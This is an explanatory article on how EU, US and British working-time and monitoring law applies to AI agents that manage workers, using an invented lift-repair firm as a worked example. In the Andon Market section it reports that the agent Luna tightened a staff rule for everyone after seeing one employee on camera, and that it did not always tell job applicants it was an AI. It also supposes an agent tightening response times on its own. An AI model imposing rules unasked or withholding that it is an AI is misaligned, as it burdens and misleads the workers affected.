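# Legal limits on AI systems that manage and monitor workers around the clock

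## What an AI manager does and which laws apply to it

Algorithmic management is the use of software, with or without AI, to do work that human managers used to do. The software may allocate tasks, set schedules, measure output, rank workers and trigger rewards or sanctions, according to *Supervisors or System Stewards?* (2026), an article from the European managers' confederation CEC European Managers. Ride-hailing apps and warehouse systems worked this way for years before conversational language models existed.

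An AI manager is an AI agent that assigns, schedules, monitors or evaluates human workers, or recommends decisions about them. An agent here means a program that pursues a goal and chooses its own next steps. Today it is usually a language model with access to tools such as email, a calendar or a payment card. The definition of an AI manager also covers software that proposes a dismissal for a person to carry out, which is a common arrangement.

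Employment law already limits what such an agent may do with people's time and privacy. Working-time rules determine when time spent waiting for a call counts as work and how much rest workers must get. Court rulings limit how closely employers may monitor workers. The European Union has also adopted rules on platform work (work that people get through apps, such as food delivery), which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026.

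Lawmakers wrote most of these rules with human managers in mind. Human managers need rest, which has always given the workers under them some protection, because a supervisor who is asleep at 03:00 sends no messages. An AI agent never goes off duty, and it can monitor many workers at once. A foreman with a dozen people in the field can check on only one at a time and has to choose whom, while an agent can check all twelve every 30 seconds while also answering calls.

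The third change is that one system can both watch workers and give them orders. In many firms, the person who looks at the camera footage does not write the staff rules, so a complaint has to pass from one to the other, and someone along the way may decide it is too minor to pursue. When one system does both jobs, that step is gone. Older software had some of these features (a delivery app also runs all night), but it applied rules that people had written. A language-model agent can read a worker's excuse for being late, reply to it, and write a new rule.

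### How common it is

Estimates of how common AI management is depend on what the survey question covers. In a survey of more than 70,000 workers in all 27 member states, published by the European Commission (2025), about 30% used AI tools themselves, and 37% said their employer used AI or other tools to monitor their working hours. Digital Watch's summary of the survey, *Most EU workers now rely on digital tools and AI*, adds that 36% reported tracking of when they enter and leave, and that algorithmic management affected about a quarter. *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), by Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, counts employees as subject to algorithmic management when computer programs monitor their performance, allocate their tasks and schedule their work.

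People who work through online platforms report far more monitoring. In a survey by Eurofound and the European Labour Authority, three-quarters of the platform workers who took part reported constant time tracking, two-thirds monitoring of their communications and half surveillance of their screens, according to WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026). Those shares cannot be assumed to hold for ordinary employees. None of these figures distinguishes an agent that runs a workforce from a program that fills in a rota, so they show how many workers already produce the data an AI manager would need, but very little about how many have an AI manager.

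### Andon Market

The best-documented AI manager is Luna, an agent powered by Anthropic's language model Claude that runs a shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, opened the shop, Andon Market, in April 2026. The lab signed a three-year lease and gave Luna $100,000, a company card, internet access and an instruction to open a store and make a profit, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Profit was Luna's only target. By August the shop had made sales but no profit, and Andon Labs says it never expected one.

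Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff, in some cases after a single phone call of five to 15 minutes. It did not always tell applicants it was an AI unless they asked. It runs the shop through email, a phone line and security cameras, while human staff do the in-person work, such as greeting customers and filling shelves. According to *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name on the shop's site, Luna makes dozens of decisions each day, including staff schedules, and "most happen without human input".

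The magazine SUCCESS reported that Luna, an AI manager, reviewed security-camera footage, found an employee looking at a phone during a slow hour, and then changed the employee handbook. The new rule on phones was stricter. A human owner might have done the same, but would have had to be looking at the right moment and would probably have spoken to that employee before changing the rules for everyone. Luna changed them after seeing one worker on camera, with no other person involved.

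In the other episode, Luna lost the staff rota the day after the opening and emailed every employee to ask somebody to come in. An agent can email everyone as easily as one person, but this meant that every employee received a work request, including anyone who had the day off.

The dismissal that made the shop famous came in July. Luna's own handbook provided for a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days and allowed termination if the lateness continued. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Luna sent informal warnings and arranged extra training but took no formal step, because the handbook had, in the lab's word, "disappeared" from its memory. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网 reports in *全球首例AI老板炒员工真相* (2026) that Luna at one point told the employee not to worry too much about being late.

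Staff at Andon Labs eventually prompted Luna to search its memory for the attendance rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. By the Chinese account, Luna first recommended a written warning and recommended dismissal only after a further prompt. People at the lab reviewed that recommendation and carried out the dismissal. Pirate Wires (2026) reported that Luna advised that a human should hold the conversation with the employee. It is doubtful that such a process would satisfy European rules on automated decisions.

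The case has also been oversold. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, saw little purpose in the shop beyond marketing for the start-up behind it, and thought that humans had led Luna to the decision. That seems right about the dismissal. It is less true of the phone rule and the mass email, which are closer to everyday management and for which no report mentions a prompt. Luna was also lenient. A part-time employee told Pirate Wires that his position was "the easiest job I've ever had" and his manager "a damn near non-entity". Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thought that a human boss would have fired the tardy employee much sooner. He also warned that developers increasingly train models to be ruthless and to follow goals, so the leniency may not last. The leniency came from a lost file, which makes it a poor safeguard, and one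 shop cannot show how reliably agents keep rules.

Accounts differ on which model managed the shop. The Star names Claude Opus 4.8 and The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6, while a photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, from December 2026, shows Claude Fable 5.2 on the shop's screen. The manager kept the same name while the system behind it changed, and a worker would have no easy way to notice.

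### Who answers for the agent

Andon Labs, not Luna, employs the staff at Andon Market, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. Its launch post promised that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", to which the company added "for now", as Fortune (2026) reported. The lab presents this arrangement as a safeguard it designed, but it is largely how employment law works. Software cannot sign an employment contract, pay a fine or be a defendant in court. The duties fall on the employer, and a message that an agent sends at 03:00 is legally the employer's message.

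An employer remains responsible for an agent it buys from someone else. It may have a claim against the vendor under their contract, but the worker's claim is against the employer. Similarly, under the EU's 1989 framework directive on health and safety at work, an employer who brings in outside specialists keeps the responsibility. An employer therefore cannot defend itself by saying that the system made the decision, and if it lets an agent draw up rotas, it needs some way of knowing what is in them.

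European law applies to the café in Stockholm that Andon Labs runs under another agent, Mona, though not to a shop in California. Mona advertised for a barista, screened the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers. Because Sweden is an EU member state, the people who work at the café have the rights that EU directives guarantee.

A directive is an EU law that sets a result every member state must achieve by a deadline. Each state chooses how to achieve it, usually through an act of its own parliament. A worker in a private firm normally cannot sue her employer on the directive alone. She relies on the national statute that carries it out, which the national court must interpret, as far as its wording allows, so as to achieve the directive's result. States may protect workers more than a directive requires, but they may protect them less only where the directive itself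 permits an exception.

The one that matters most for an agent that never sleeps is Directive 2003/88, the Working Time Directive. It divides a worker's life into two parts. Working time is time when a worker is working, at the employer's disposal and carrying out duties; all other time is rest. There is no third category in between for a person who is half available. On that division rest the basic limits:

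- **Weekly hours:** no more than 48 on average, overtime included. The averaging period is normally up to four months, so a 60-hour week can be lawful if other weeks are lighter.
- **Daily rest:** at least 11 consecutive hours in every 24. This limit has no averaging, and a short night on Tuesday is a breach even if the worker sleeps all Wednesday.
- **Weekly rest:** at least 24 uninterrupted hours in every seven days, on top of the 11 hours of daily rest.

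Member states may make exceptions, for example by letting individual workers agree to exceed the 48-hour limit, or by varying the rest periods for some kinds of work if workers get equivalent rest.

Two courts decide what European workers' rights mean in practice, and people often confuse them. The Court of Justice, in Luxembourg, is the EU's highest court and interprets EU law. When a national court hearing a dispute over working time is unsure what the directive means, it sends the Court of Justice a question. The national court then uses the answer to decide the case, and courts in the other member states have to follow the same reading. Most of the law on standby, the time when a worker is not working but must be reachable and ready to start, comes from the court's answers to such questions.

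The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty among 46 states, including the United Kingdom. It is not an EU body. A worker who objects to monitoring goes to the national courts first and, after losing there, brings a complaint against the state, arguing that its courts failed to protect the worker's private life. Because the complaint is against the state, the Strasbourg court never orders an employer to stop monitoring, but its rulings set out what national judges must weigh when an employer wants to monitor workers.

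### A lift-repair firm

An invented firm can be used to test the rules. It repairs lifts in an EU country and employs 12 technicians, who work 40 hours a week, from 08:00 to 16:30 on five days with a half-hour break. Lifts also break down at night with people inside, so one technician is on standby every night from 18:00 to 08:00, in rotation. The technician on standby may be at home or anywhere else, but has to reply to a call within 10 minutes and be on site within 45. On average, there is a call-out every other night.

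An agent runs all of this. It assigns the day's repairs, draws up the standby rota, takes the night calls and sends out the technician. It receives each van's location every 30 seconds, or 1,020 positions per van over a working day and more than 12,000 for the fleet. It also sees all idle time, meaning any time a technician is on shift but not on a job. It is technically able to message the 11 technicians who are not on standby if one of them lives closer to the broken lift.

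An agent could quickly draw up the firm's rota, in which each technician is on standby one night in 12 and can expect a call-out about once in 24 nights. If only the call-outs count as working time, and each takes two hours, they add about 35 minutes to the average week, and the firm is far below the 48-hour limit. If the whole standby period counts, each technician's 14 hours every twelfth night add 8 hours and 10 minutes. The average week is then 48 hours and 10 minutes, which is ten minutes over the legal limit.

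## When standby counts as working time in European Union law

The average week at the lift-repair firm exceeds the 48-hour limit, by ten minutes, only if every hour of a standby night counts as working time. The Working Time Directive has no category between work and rest, so an evening that a technician spends on standby at home must count as one or the other, even if no lift breaks down.

The European Commission's 2023 guidance in the Official Journal of the European Union divides the directive's definition of working time into three conditions, all of which must hold. The worker must be at the workplace or at a place the employer has chosen, must be at the employer's disposal, and must be carrying out duties. How hard the person works makes no difference. Waiting can meet the third condition, because the Court of Justice decided in its first cases on the subject that waiting can be a duty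 in itself.

### Waiting at the workplace

In SIMAP (2000), doctors in Spanish primary care teams worked from 08:00 to 15:00 and, every 11 days, stayed on call from 15:00 until 08:00 the next morning. The Court of Justice held that all time on call at the health centre was working time, because a doctor who has to be present and available is already doing her job. When the doctors only had to be reachable and could go where they liked, only the time they spent actually working counted.

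In Jaeger (2003), the court ruled that a German doctor's on-call time at the hospital was working time, even when he slept in a room the hospital provided. A doctor who must stay in the building is away from family and friends and has little control over how to spend the night. If employers could count such nights as rest, the minimum rest periods would mean very little. Some employers counted each on-call hour as a fraction of an hour. In Dellas (2005), a case about a special needs teacher in residential homes, the court rejected such ratios where they did not meet all the directive's minimum requirements.

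An employer who requires workers to wait at a workplace separate from their home must count all of that time as working time, however rarely they are called. If the lift firm made its on-call technician sleep at the depot, each standby night would add 14 hours to that technician's working week. For a worker who lives at the workplace, such as a resident caretaker, whether standby counts depends on how tightly the employer restricts the worker's time, according to the guidance in the Official Journal.

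### Waiting at home

In *Ville de Nivelles v Rudy Matzak* (2018), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that standby time can count as working time. Matzak was a volunteer firefighter in the Belgian town of Nivelles who also worked for a private company. While on standby, he had to be able to reach the fire station within eight minutes in normal traffic. He sued the town in 2009 for pay for his standby hours, and a Brussels labour court eventually asked the Court of Justice whether such hours could be working time.

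Their reasoning relied on Matzak's duties to be physically present at home, a place the town had determined, and to get to work quickly from there. According to the press release *Stand-by time of a worker at home who is obliged to respond* (2018), those duties together "very significantly restrict a worker's opportunities for other activities".

The facts do not fit that reasoning perfectly. The fire service's regulations, as quoted in the judgment, required firefighters on standby to stay within eight minutes of the station, so Matzak could apparently have waited in a nearby café instead of at home. It was therefore unclear after 2018 whether a short response time would be enough to make standby count as working time if workers could choose where to wait.

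The court also held that Matzak was a worker under the directive, regardless of his status under Belgian law. The town called him a volunteer, but he did real work under its direction for pay. A member state may relax several of the rest rules for fire services, but it may not change the definition of working time.

Three months later the Labour Court in Mons ruled that Belgian law now required full pay for all standby at home, according to CESI, a European trade union confederation. CESI expected public authorities to conclude that if standby costs the same at home as at the station, they do better to keep firefighters at the station, where they can set off eight minutes sooner.

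### The test since 2021

On 9 March 2021 the court's Grand Chamber, a panel of 15 judges that hears important cases, gave two more judgments on standby. Neither employer had ordered the worker to stay in a particular place.

Radiotelevizija Slovenija concerned a technician who looked after television transmitters in the Slovenian mountains. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, he worked from noon to midnight and was on standby from 06:00 to noon at 20% of his basic pay. During standby he had to answer the phone and be able to return to the site within an hour. The sites were so remote that he lived on site while on duty, with little to do in his free time.

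Stadt Offenbach concerned a German firefighter who commanded operations. On standby, he had to be able to reach the town boundary within 20 minutes, in uniform and in a service vehicle that had priority in traffic. A weekend on standby lasted 62 hours and could follow a 42-hour working week. According to *Opinion of Advocate General Pitruzzella delivered on 6 October 2020* (Pitruzzella, 2020), an independent opinion given to the court before it ruled, he was on standby 126 times between 2013 and 2015 and had to respond on 20 occasions. He complained that he could only start activities with his children that he could drop at once. His employer replied that 20 minutes in a priority vehicle gave him a wide area to move in. Germany's highest courts had used different criteria for such cases. The Federal Labour Court treated standby with a 20-minute response time as working time, while the Federal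 Administrative Court considered how likely a call was.

The Court of Justice set out the same test in both cases. An entire standby period is working time if the constraints on the worker "objectively and very significantly" affect the worker's ability to manage freely the time when their services are not needed, and to devote it to their own interests. If the constraints are weaker, only the work actually done counts. Because the test is objective, the result does not depend on whether a particular technician likes spending evenings at home.

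National courts have to apply the test to all the facts together. These facts count:

- **Response time.** This is the time the worker has to resume work after a call. If it is only a few minutes, the whole period is in principle working time, because the worker cannot plan even a short leisure activity.
- **Frequency and length of calls.** Frequent calls that each bring a substantial amount of work also make the whole period working time in principle, where a court can estimate the frequency. Rare calls do not rescue an employer whose response time is very short.
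- **Other duties.** Examples are having to keep a uniform or equipment at hand, or facing a penalty for arriving late.
- **Facilities the employer grants.** A priority vehicle makes a short response time easier to live with, as does the right to decline some calls or to do another job while waiting.

Courts may consider only constraints imposed by the employer, the law or a collective agreement. The court excluded difficulties that come from nature or the worker's own choices, according to its press release *A period of stand-by time according to a stand-by system* (2021). The Slovenian technician could not rely on the lack of things to do on a mountain. The Offenbach firefighter could not rely on living far from the town either, according to the law report in ICLR's *RJ v Stadt Offenbach am Main* (2021).

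The court left the final classification of both men's standby to the national courts. According to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *D. J. v Radiotelevizija Slovenija* (2021), the Slovenian technician's standby hours were not working time in their entirety unless an overall assessment showed sufficiently heavy constraints. The agency's *RJ v Stadt Offenbach am Main* (2021) states that the firefighter's hours were working time "solely if" such an assessment showed those constraints.

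### Breaks and second jobs

Later in 2021 the court applied the test to standby during short breaks. Dopravní podnik, Prague's transport company, gave a company firefighter two unpaid 30-minute breaks a day, but he had to carry a device that could call him out and respond within two minutes, according to L&E Global's *CJEU applies working time case law*. The court held that a break on those terms is working time. It based this on the duty to be ready within two minutes and disregarded the limits that any half-hour break places on what a person can do.

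*MG v Dublin City Council* (2021), an Irish case decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, best shows how the factors combine. A part-time firefighter was on standby 24 hours a day, seven days a week, except during leave and agreed absences. After a call, he had to try to reach the station within five minutes and had to be there within ten. But he could be anywhere within range, miss a quarter of the calls, and do other paid work, in his case driving a taxi, for up to 48 hours a week on average. These freedoms counted against treating his standby as working time, although the ten-minute limit, compared with the facts of *Matzak*, suggested that it was.

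The court called the possibility of a second job "an important indication" that the constraints were not major, provided the worker could really do that job for a significant part of the standby time. Permission to drive a taxi would carry little weight if calls came so often, or took so long, that a driver could not earn a living between them. The court did not count the firefighter's need to live and work near the station as a constraint, because he could choose where near the station to do so.

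His claim eventually failed, as The Irish Times reported in *Firefighter’s claim that being on call meant he was working 24/7* (2023). If it had succeeded, all 168 hours of his ordinary week would have counted as working time, which no rota could have made lawful. The Irish tribunal had heard that firefighters like him, who are paid a retainer to be available, made up 70% of the country's total.

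The response times in these cases do not line up with the results:

| Case | Response time | Where the worker could be | Was all of it working time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaeger | Immediate | At the hospital | Yes |
| Dopravní podnik | 2 minutes | On a break during the shift | Yes |
| Matzak | 8 minutes | At home | Yes |
| Dublin City Council | 10 minutes | Anywhere within range, including a second job | No |
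| Stadt Offenbach | 20 minutes | Anywhere within range | Only if the German court found very significant constraints |
| Radiotelevizija Slovenija | 1 hour | Anywhere within range | Not unless the Slovenian court found very significant constraints |

Matzak's standby counted as working time, while the Dublin firefighter's counted as rest. The two-minute difference in their response times does not explain this, because the Dublin firefighter could also decline calls and do other paid work. A worker with 20 minutes to respond but no such freedom might have a stronger claim to working time than he did.

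### Is the threshold too high?

Zahn (2021), in *Does Stand-by Time Count as Working Time*, criticised the March 2021 judgments for reversing a presumption. After Matzak, in her reading, standby at home was working time if the worker remained in effect at the employer's disposal. Since 2021 it has been rest unless the worker can show a very significant constraint. She also objected that the court did not define the threshold, so national courts will have to devise their own sliding scales and may diverge. The Slovenian technician spent his tours of duty on a mountain with one colleague. Zahn found it hard to imagine a worker with less free time, but the court would not say whether even he met the threshold.

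The objection about uncertainty is convincing. The objection about a reversal is weaker, because the court had already spoken of very significant restrictions in Matzak, and it had understood Mr Matzak to be confined to his home, unlike the two workers in the 2021 cases. In 2021 the court settled the question that Matzak had left open by putting the burden on workers who are free to move about.

An older complaint is that the law treats all time as either work or rest. Legal scholars have proposed a third category for time that is neither work nor proper rest, because a worker on standby has less freedom than one who is off duty, even if the constraints are mild. If all mild standby counts as rest, an employer can put a worker on standby between every two shifts. Pitruzzella found the needs behind these proposals understandable but treated the two categories as current law.

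In defence of the high threshold, Lewis Silkin welcomed the clear statement that only restrictions from the employer, the law or a collective agreement matter. Employers can check and loosen their own standby rules, but they cannot control the weather or where their staff live. The firm also observed that workers, rather than employers, now bear many of the practical difficulties. For workers, the incentive that CESI described is a better argument for the threshold. If lightly restricted standby at home counted in full, employers would have less reason to let people wait at home. The Dublin firefighter, for example, would probably have lost either his retainer or his taxi work.

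The threshold leaves a good deal to national judges. In a later Irish case, Mr Justice Barr of the High Court used the Dublin test to review a Labour Court decision and was satisfied that the Labour Court had considered the relevant factors, according to The Legal 500. Such review ensures that a tribunal has looked at the right facts, but it does little to ensure that similar cases get the same result.

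### Hours, pay and health

Most of the workers in these cases were seeking pay, but the directive regulates pay only during annual leave. An employer may pay a lower rate for quiet hours than for call-outs even if all of them are working time, and may pay an allowance for standby that counts as rest. Whether a technician gets a full wage for a standby night therefore depends on national law, the collective agreement and the contract. In Offenbach, the firefighter's pay claim depended on whether his standby was working time, because German law gave him the pay he wanted only if his hours exceeded the EU maximum.

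Even when standby legally counts as rest, the 1989 framework directive on health and safety requires employers to assess and prevent risks to their workers, including stress and burnout. In the March 2021 judgments, the court concluded that employers may not make such standby periods so long or so frequent that they endanger health. Workers must be able to withdraw from their working environment for enough consecutive hours to recover. The court gave no number of nights or hours and left the details to the member states.

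### The lift firm's standby nights

A court would probably treat the lift technician's standby as rest, apart from the call-outs. The technician has 45 minutes to reach a broken lift, compared with 20 minutes in Offenbach and an hour in the Slovenian case, and may spend the evening anywhere within range. But a call comes every other night, about three times as often as in Offenbach, and takes two hours, which weighs in favour of working time.

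The duty to reply within ten minutes is harder to assess. The court measures response time until the worker resumes work. If a reply only confirms that the technician is on the way, she resumes work when she reaches the lift. If the agent expects her to diagnose the fault by phone and advise the people inside, she is at work as soon as she answers, so a lawyer could argue that her response time is ten minutes. The argument might fail, since the Offenbach firefighter also had to make decisions by phone and the court still looked at his 20-minute journey. But the German court that referred his case expected the place where a worker waits to matter less as work becomes digital. If a worker can do the whole job on a laptop, her response time ends when she opens it.

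The firm's managers should also know who can change these terms. Luna, the agent that ran the shop in San Francisco, tightened a staff rule after seeing one employee on camera. If the lift firm's agent reacted to an angry customer by cutting the response time from 45 minutes to eight, the change could turn every standby night into 14 hours of working time. This is a reason to include response times among the limits in an agent's goals.

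The weekly limit would then become tight. The directive allows 816 hours of working time over the four-month averaging period, which is about 17 weeks. Ordinary shifts take up 680 of those hours, leaving each technician 136, enough for nine full standby nights of 14 hours. Twelve technicians could therefore cover only 108 of the 119 nights, and 13 would still leave two uncovered. The firm would need 14 technicians, or would have to give time off from ordinary shifts. A technician who took a tenth night would need only four ordinary hours off to stay within the average. Daily rest would be a bigger obstacle, since nobody can get 11 consecutive hours off between a day shift and a night that counts as work.

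The 40 hours in this calculation may be too low. If the agent sends technicians questions during their half-hour lunch break and expects an answer within two minutes, the break is working time on the reasoning in Dopravní podnik. That would add two and a half hours a week and leave room for six standby nights in 17 weeks instead of nine.

Travel can also count. In Tyco, the court held that technicians who installed security equipment were working when they drove from home to their first customer and from their last customer back home, because they had no fixed workplace. If the lift technicians spend 20 minutes on each of these journeys outside their shift, they work another three hours and 20 minutes a week. With the lunch breaks and journeys included, each technician could do only two standby nights in 17 weeks.

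Employers must have an objective, reliable and accessible system for measuring each worker's daily working time. The agent at the lift firm already has most of the data, including the van positions, the messages and the time of each reply, but it would need to count the right periods as working time.

### When an agent sends optional offers

The agent can also message the 11 technicians who are not on standby. Suppose a lift stops at 22:00 and the agent offers the job, with a bonus, to an off-duty technician who lives nearby. She is free to decline. If the agent did this only for emergencies, she would get at most three or four messages a week. But since messages take almost no effort to send, it might also offer her routine jobs to clear the next day's schedule, sending her several messages every evening.

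Under the reasoning in the Dublin case, a worker's evening does not become working time just because she receives job offers she may freely decline. The Dublin firefighter's standby counted as rest even though he had to attend three-quarters of the calls, and the lift technician need not attend any. If she accepts a job, only the job itself counts as working time.

That holds only if the offers are optional in practice. According to the guidance in the Official Journal, national courts must examine actual working conditions as well as the legal rules, and penalties for slow responses are among the constraints that count. If an agent records who declined and gives those technicians worse shifts, it penalises refusal even if the handbook lists no penalty. The two sides in the Dublin case disagreed on this point. The council maintained that a late firefighter lost only the fee for that call,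 while the firefighter feared discipline or dismissal. At the lift firm, the agent's records would help settle such a dispute, because a court could compare who declined offers with who got which shifts afterwards.

Job offers that expire quickly are a harder case. If a job goes to whoever replies first, a technician who needs the money has to keep checking her phone. The employer could argue that she does so by choice, and the court disregards difficulties that come from a worker's own choices, but she could reply that the employer chose to assign jobs this way. None of the judgments above involved such offers, and either argument could succeed.

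The test also measures interruptions poorly. Courts look at how often the worker has to carry out an activity and how long it takes. Declining an offer takes a few seconds, so 20 messages in an evening add up to almost no work, although they could easily spoil the evening. The duty to protect health is more useful here because it requires that workers can withdraw from work for enough consecutive hours, however the law classifies the evening. Whether each message also interrupts the 11 hours of daily rest is a separate question.

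The jobs that technicians accept also count toward the weekly limit. With 40 ordinary hours and an average of 35 minutes of call-outs, each technician has seven hours and 25 minutes left. That leaves room for three extra two-hour jobs a week, but a fourth would raise the average to 48 hours and 35 minutes, which is over the limit. The agent would then have to stop sending that technician offers, even if she wanted more work, unless national law lets individual workers agree to longer hours and she has done so.

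## Waiting time in American and British law

If the lift firm were in the United States, its agent could keep offering jobs to a technician who had already worked 48 hours that week. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, the main federal law on pay and hours, sets no maximum on adults' working hours. It requires a minimum wage and, for most employees, one and a half times the regular rate for hours above 40 in a week. Whether waiting counts as work therefore affects how much an American employer owes, but not how much rest the worker gets.

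### Engaged to wait or waiting to be engaged

The American rules come from two cases about fire guards that the US Supreme Court decided on the same day. The guards in *Armour & Co. v. Wantock* (1944) protected a soap factory in Chicago. They looked after the fire equipment from 08:00 to 17:00 and then stayed until the next morning in the company's fire hall, where they slept, ate and played cards. Alarms and repairs took less than half an hour a week. The court rejected the company's argument that playing cards is not work, saying that an employer may hire someone to "do nothing but wait for something to happen". The test was whether the time mainly benefited the employer or the employee. The court upheld a judgment that counted the waiting time as work but left out the usual hours for sleep and meals, an exclusion the guards had not appealed.

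The other case, Skidmore v. Swift, concerned seven employees of a Texas packing plant who agreed to spend three or four nights a week in or near the fire hall. There were no fires, and they earned 50 cents, later 64, for each alarm they answered. The lower courts rejected their claim because they thought such waiting could not be work. The Supreme Court held that this was a legal error and sent the case back. It declined to lay down a formula, but judges have since been guided by its distinction between two kinds of waiting. If an employee was "engaged to wait", waiting is part of the job and the employer pays for it, but if the employee "waited to be engaged", the employer pays only for the task.

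Under the US federal regulation *On-call time*, in the eCFR, an on-call employee is working if she must stay on the premises, or so close that she cannot use the time for her own purposes, but not if she only has to leave word where she can be reached. A lift technician who carries a phone and has 45 minutes to reach the site falls somewhere between these two cases.

### Why most on-call time at home is unpaid

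Federal appeals courts, each covering a group of states called a circuit, have filled the gap with lists of factors. The best-known list comes from Owens v. Local 169, a 1992 decision of the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states. The court asked how free the employee was to pursue personal activities, and what the two sides had agreed. To measure freedom, it considered:

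- whether the employee had to live on the premises
- whether limits on where the employee could go were excessive
- whether calls were so frequent as to be unduly restrictive
- whether a fixed response time was unduly restrictive
- whether employees could easily trade on-call duties
- whether a pager could ease the restrictions
- whether the employee had in fact used the time for personal activities

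*Your employee is on call but is your employee working*, a note by the law firm LCW, points out that the list is not exhaustive. No factor decides a case alone, but several have moved in employers' favour since 1992 because almost everyone now carries a phone. The question about agreements can also hurt workers, since someone who accepts a job knowing that on-call nights are unpaid has arguably agreed to that.

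The Tenth Circuit's *Barnes v. Omnicell* (2024) resembles the lift technician's situation. Larry Barnes repaired machines that dispense medication in hospitals and was on call outside his 40-hour week. He had to respond by phone within an hour and, for urgent faults, generally reach the site within six. He claimed more than $2 million for being on duty around the clock. He lost because he could spend the time between calls as he wished and received no calls on at least half of his on-call days. The decision is not binding precedent, Barnes argued his case without a lawyer, and many of his exhibits were excluded.

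The court contrasted his position with that of firefighters in Emporia, Kansas, who had won in 1991. They had to report within 20 minutes, faced discipline if they were late or missed a call, and received three to five calls per 24-hour shift. Workers with short response times rarely win unless calls are also frequent. In May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026), a federal court in Michigan rejected a claim by a hospice nurse who had to respond within 15 minutes but could still get on with activities at home.

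Workers also have to prove their hours. In the Ninth Circuit's *Varner v. Shoreside Petroleum, Inc* (2020), a dispatcher in Alaska had looked after the company phone for 11,974 hours outside his day shifts, or almost 500 full days. He lost his claim for the waiting time. The trial court thought he might be owed overtime for some of the time he spent answering calls, but he had produced no evidence of those hours. The evidence was also incomplete in an earlier Ninth Circuit case, whose opinion is published by Justia. Dispatch logs showed 137 radio contacts in three months, but nobody had recorded the calls that came by other routes, and the judges declined to guess. An AI manager's message log would fill this gap if the worker can get it.

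### Small requests add up

Under US federal rules, employers must count work they know about as working time, even if the employee does it at home. Managers who do not want the work done have a duty to stop it (Code of Federal Regulations, 2009). If an employer's AI agent asks a worker a question at 21:00, the employer could hardly deny knowing about the answer.

Employers usually argue that the time was "de minimis", meaning too trivial and irregular to be worth recording. Two recent rulings have narrowed that defence. Manatt's *De Minimis Time Must Be Compensated, Tenth Circuit Rules* describes a case in which an employer had to pay a claim worth only about $125 a year, because the tasks took place before every shift and were easy to estimate. The Ninth Circuit's *Cadena v. Customer Connexx LLC* (2024) revived a claim by call-centre workers for the minutes they spent starting up and shutting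 down their computers. Both cases concerned regular tasks at the edges of a shift, whereas an AI agent's messages may come at any time. Still, it is hard to argue that the time is too difficult to measure when software records every message to the second.

In July 2026 the US Labor Department applied the rules to an engineer who services hospital scanners. His employer sent him three to five job requests between 07:00 and 08:00, before his paid shift. The department's *FLSA2026-10* (2026) concluded that the 15 seconds he took to accept each request were probably unpaid, but that the five to ten minutes he spent phoning each client were work. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind* (2026), a note by the law firm FordHarrison, explains that the drive after the first call is also paid if such calls fill most of the hour.

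The 15 seconds in the letter were unpaid under a 1996 law on commuting in company vehicles, which excludes minor tasks that go with the commute. The letter therefore does not give employers general permission to send short messages without paying for the time spent on them. A job offer that reaches a technician on her sofa at 21:00 is not part of a commute. If she got 20 of them every weekday evening and spent 15 seconds on each, she would spend 25 minutes a week on them, and whether that time is work depends on whether she has to look at the offers.

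### California's breaks and call-in shifts

California is stricter about breaks. In *Augustus v. ABM Security Services, Inc.* (2016), security guards had to keep radios and pagers on during the ten-minute rest breaks that state law guarantees. The California Supreme Court's majority held that an employer must give up all control during a rest break, and that a worker who must stay reachable is still under control. Such a worker cannot walk five minutes away or count on finishing a phone call about childcare. The decision reinstated an award of about $90 million.

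Justice Kruger, who dissented on this point, noted that the record showed no break interrupted by a call. Guards had used their breaks to walk, smoke and read. In her view, merely having to carry a pager is not work, just as a doctor dining out with a pager is not working. She seems to have been right about the guards' actual experience. But the majority's rule is much easier to apply, since nobody has to count interruptions or argue about how many are too many. A ten-minute break also leaves little time to recover from even one interruption.

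Federal law comes closer to Kruger's view. In the Sixth Circuit's *Westerling v. East Tennessee Children's Hospital Association, Inc.* (2026), a hospital guard sought pay for 30-minute meal breaks during which he had to monitor a radio. The court held that listening for a call is not a substantial duty. Frequent interruptions could have made the breaks paid time, but his complaint did not describe any.

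The California rule protects breaks within a shift. For on-call time at home, the state's courts also weigh the restrictions on workers case by case, and they have ruled that employers need not pay for some of it.

A separate California rule requires employers to give "reporting time pay" to employees who report for work and are sent home. It equals pay for half the scheduled shift, with a minimum of two hours and a maximum of four. The clothing retailer Tilly's scheduled on-call shifts and told staff to phone two hours beforehand to find out whether they were needed. It paid nothing to those it did not need, and staff who failed to phone faced discipline. In *Ward v. Tilly's, Inc* (2019), the California Court of Appeal held that phoning in counted as reporting, because employees who had to keep the time free could not take another job, attend classes or make plans. A dissenting judge relied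 on the rule's original meaning in the 1940s, when reporting meant turning up. The federal Ninth Circuit followed the majority in 2020, according to Seyfarth's *Litigating California Wage & Hour Class and PAGA Actions*.

An agent that adjusts the rota hour by hour could easily recreate this system. If the agent required the lift technicians to check an app at 16:00 to learn whether they had an evening shift, an employer under the same rule would owe at least two hours' pay to each technician who wasn't needed. Britain is moving in the same direction with the Employment Rights Act 2025, which provides for payments when employers cancel shifts at short notice, though the government planned to bring that part into force only in 2027.

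### Uber drivers in Britain

The leading British case on waiting is Uber v Aslam (2021), which concerned drivers who were free to stay at home. The UK Supreme Court unanimously held that Uber's London drivers were "workers", a category between employees and the self-employed that carries rights to the minimum wage, paid holiday and rest. The drivers had to prove this from the facts, without the presumption of employment that EU law now gives platform workers.

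Uber argued that if the drivers were workers at all, they were working only while carrying passengers. The court upheld the tribunal's finding that a driver was working whenever the app was on, he was in the area where he was licensed to work, and he was able and willing to accept trips. Waiting met the definition of working time that British law had copied from the EU directive. Uber needed a pool of available drivers to promise passengers a car within minutes, so waiting drivers were already doing something for Uber.

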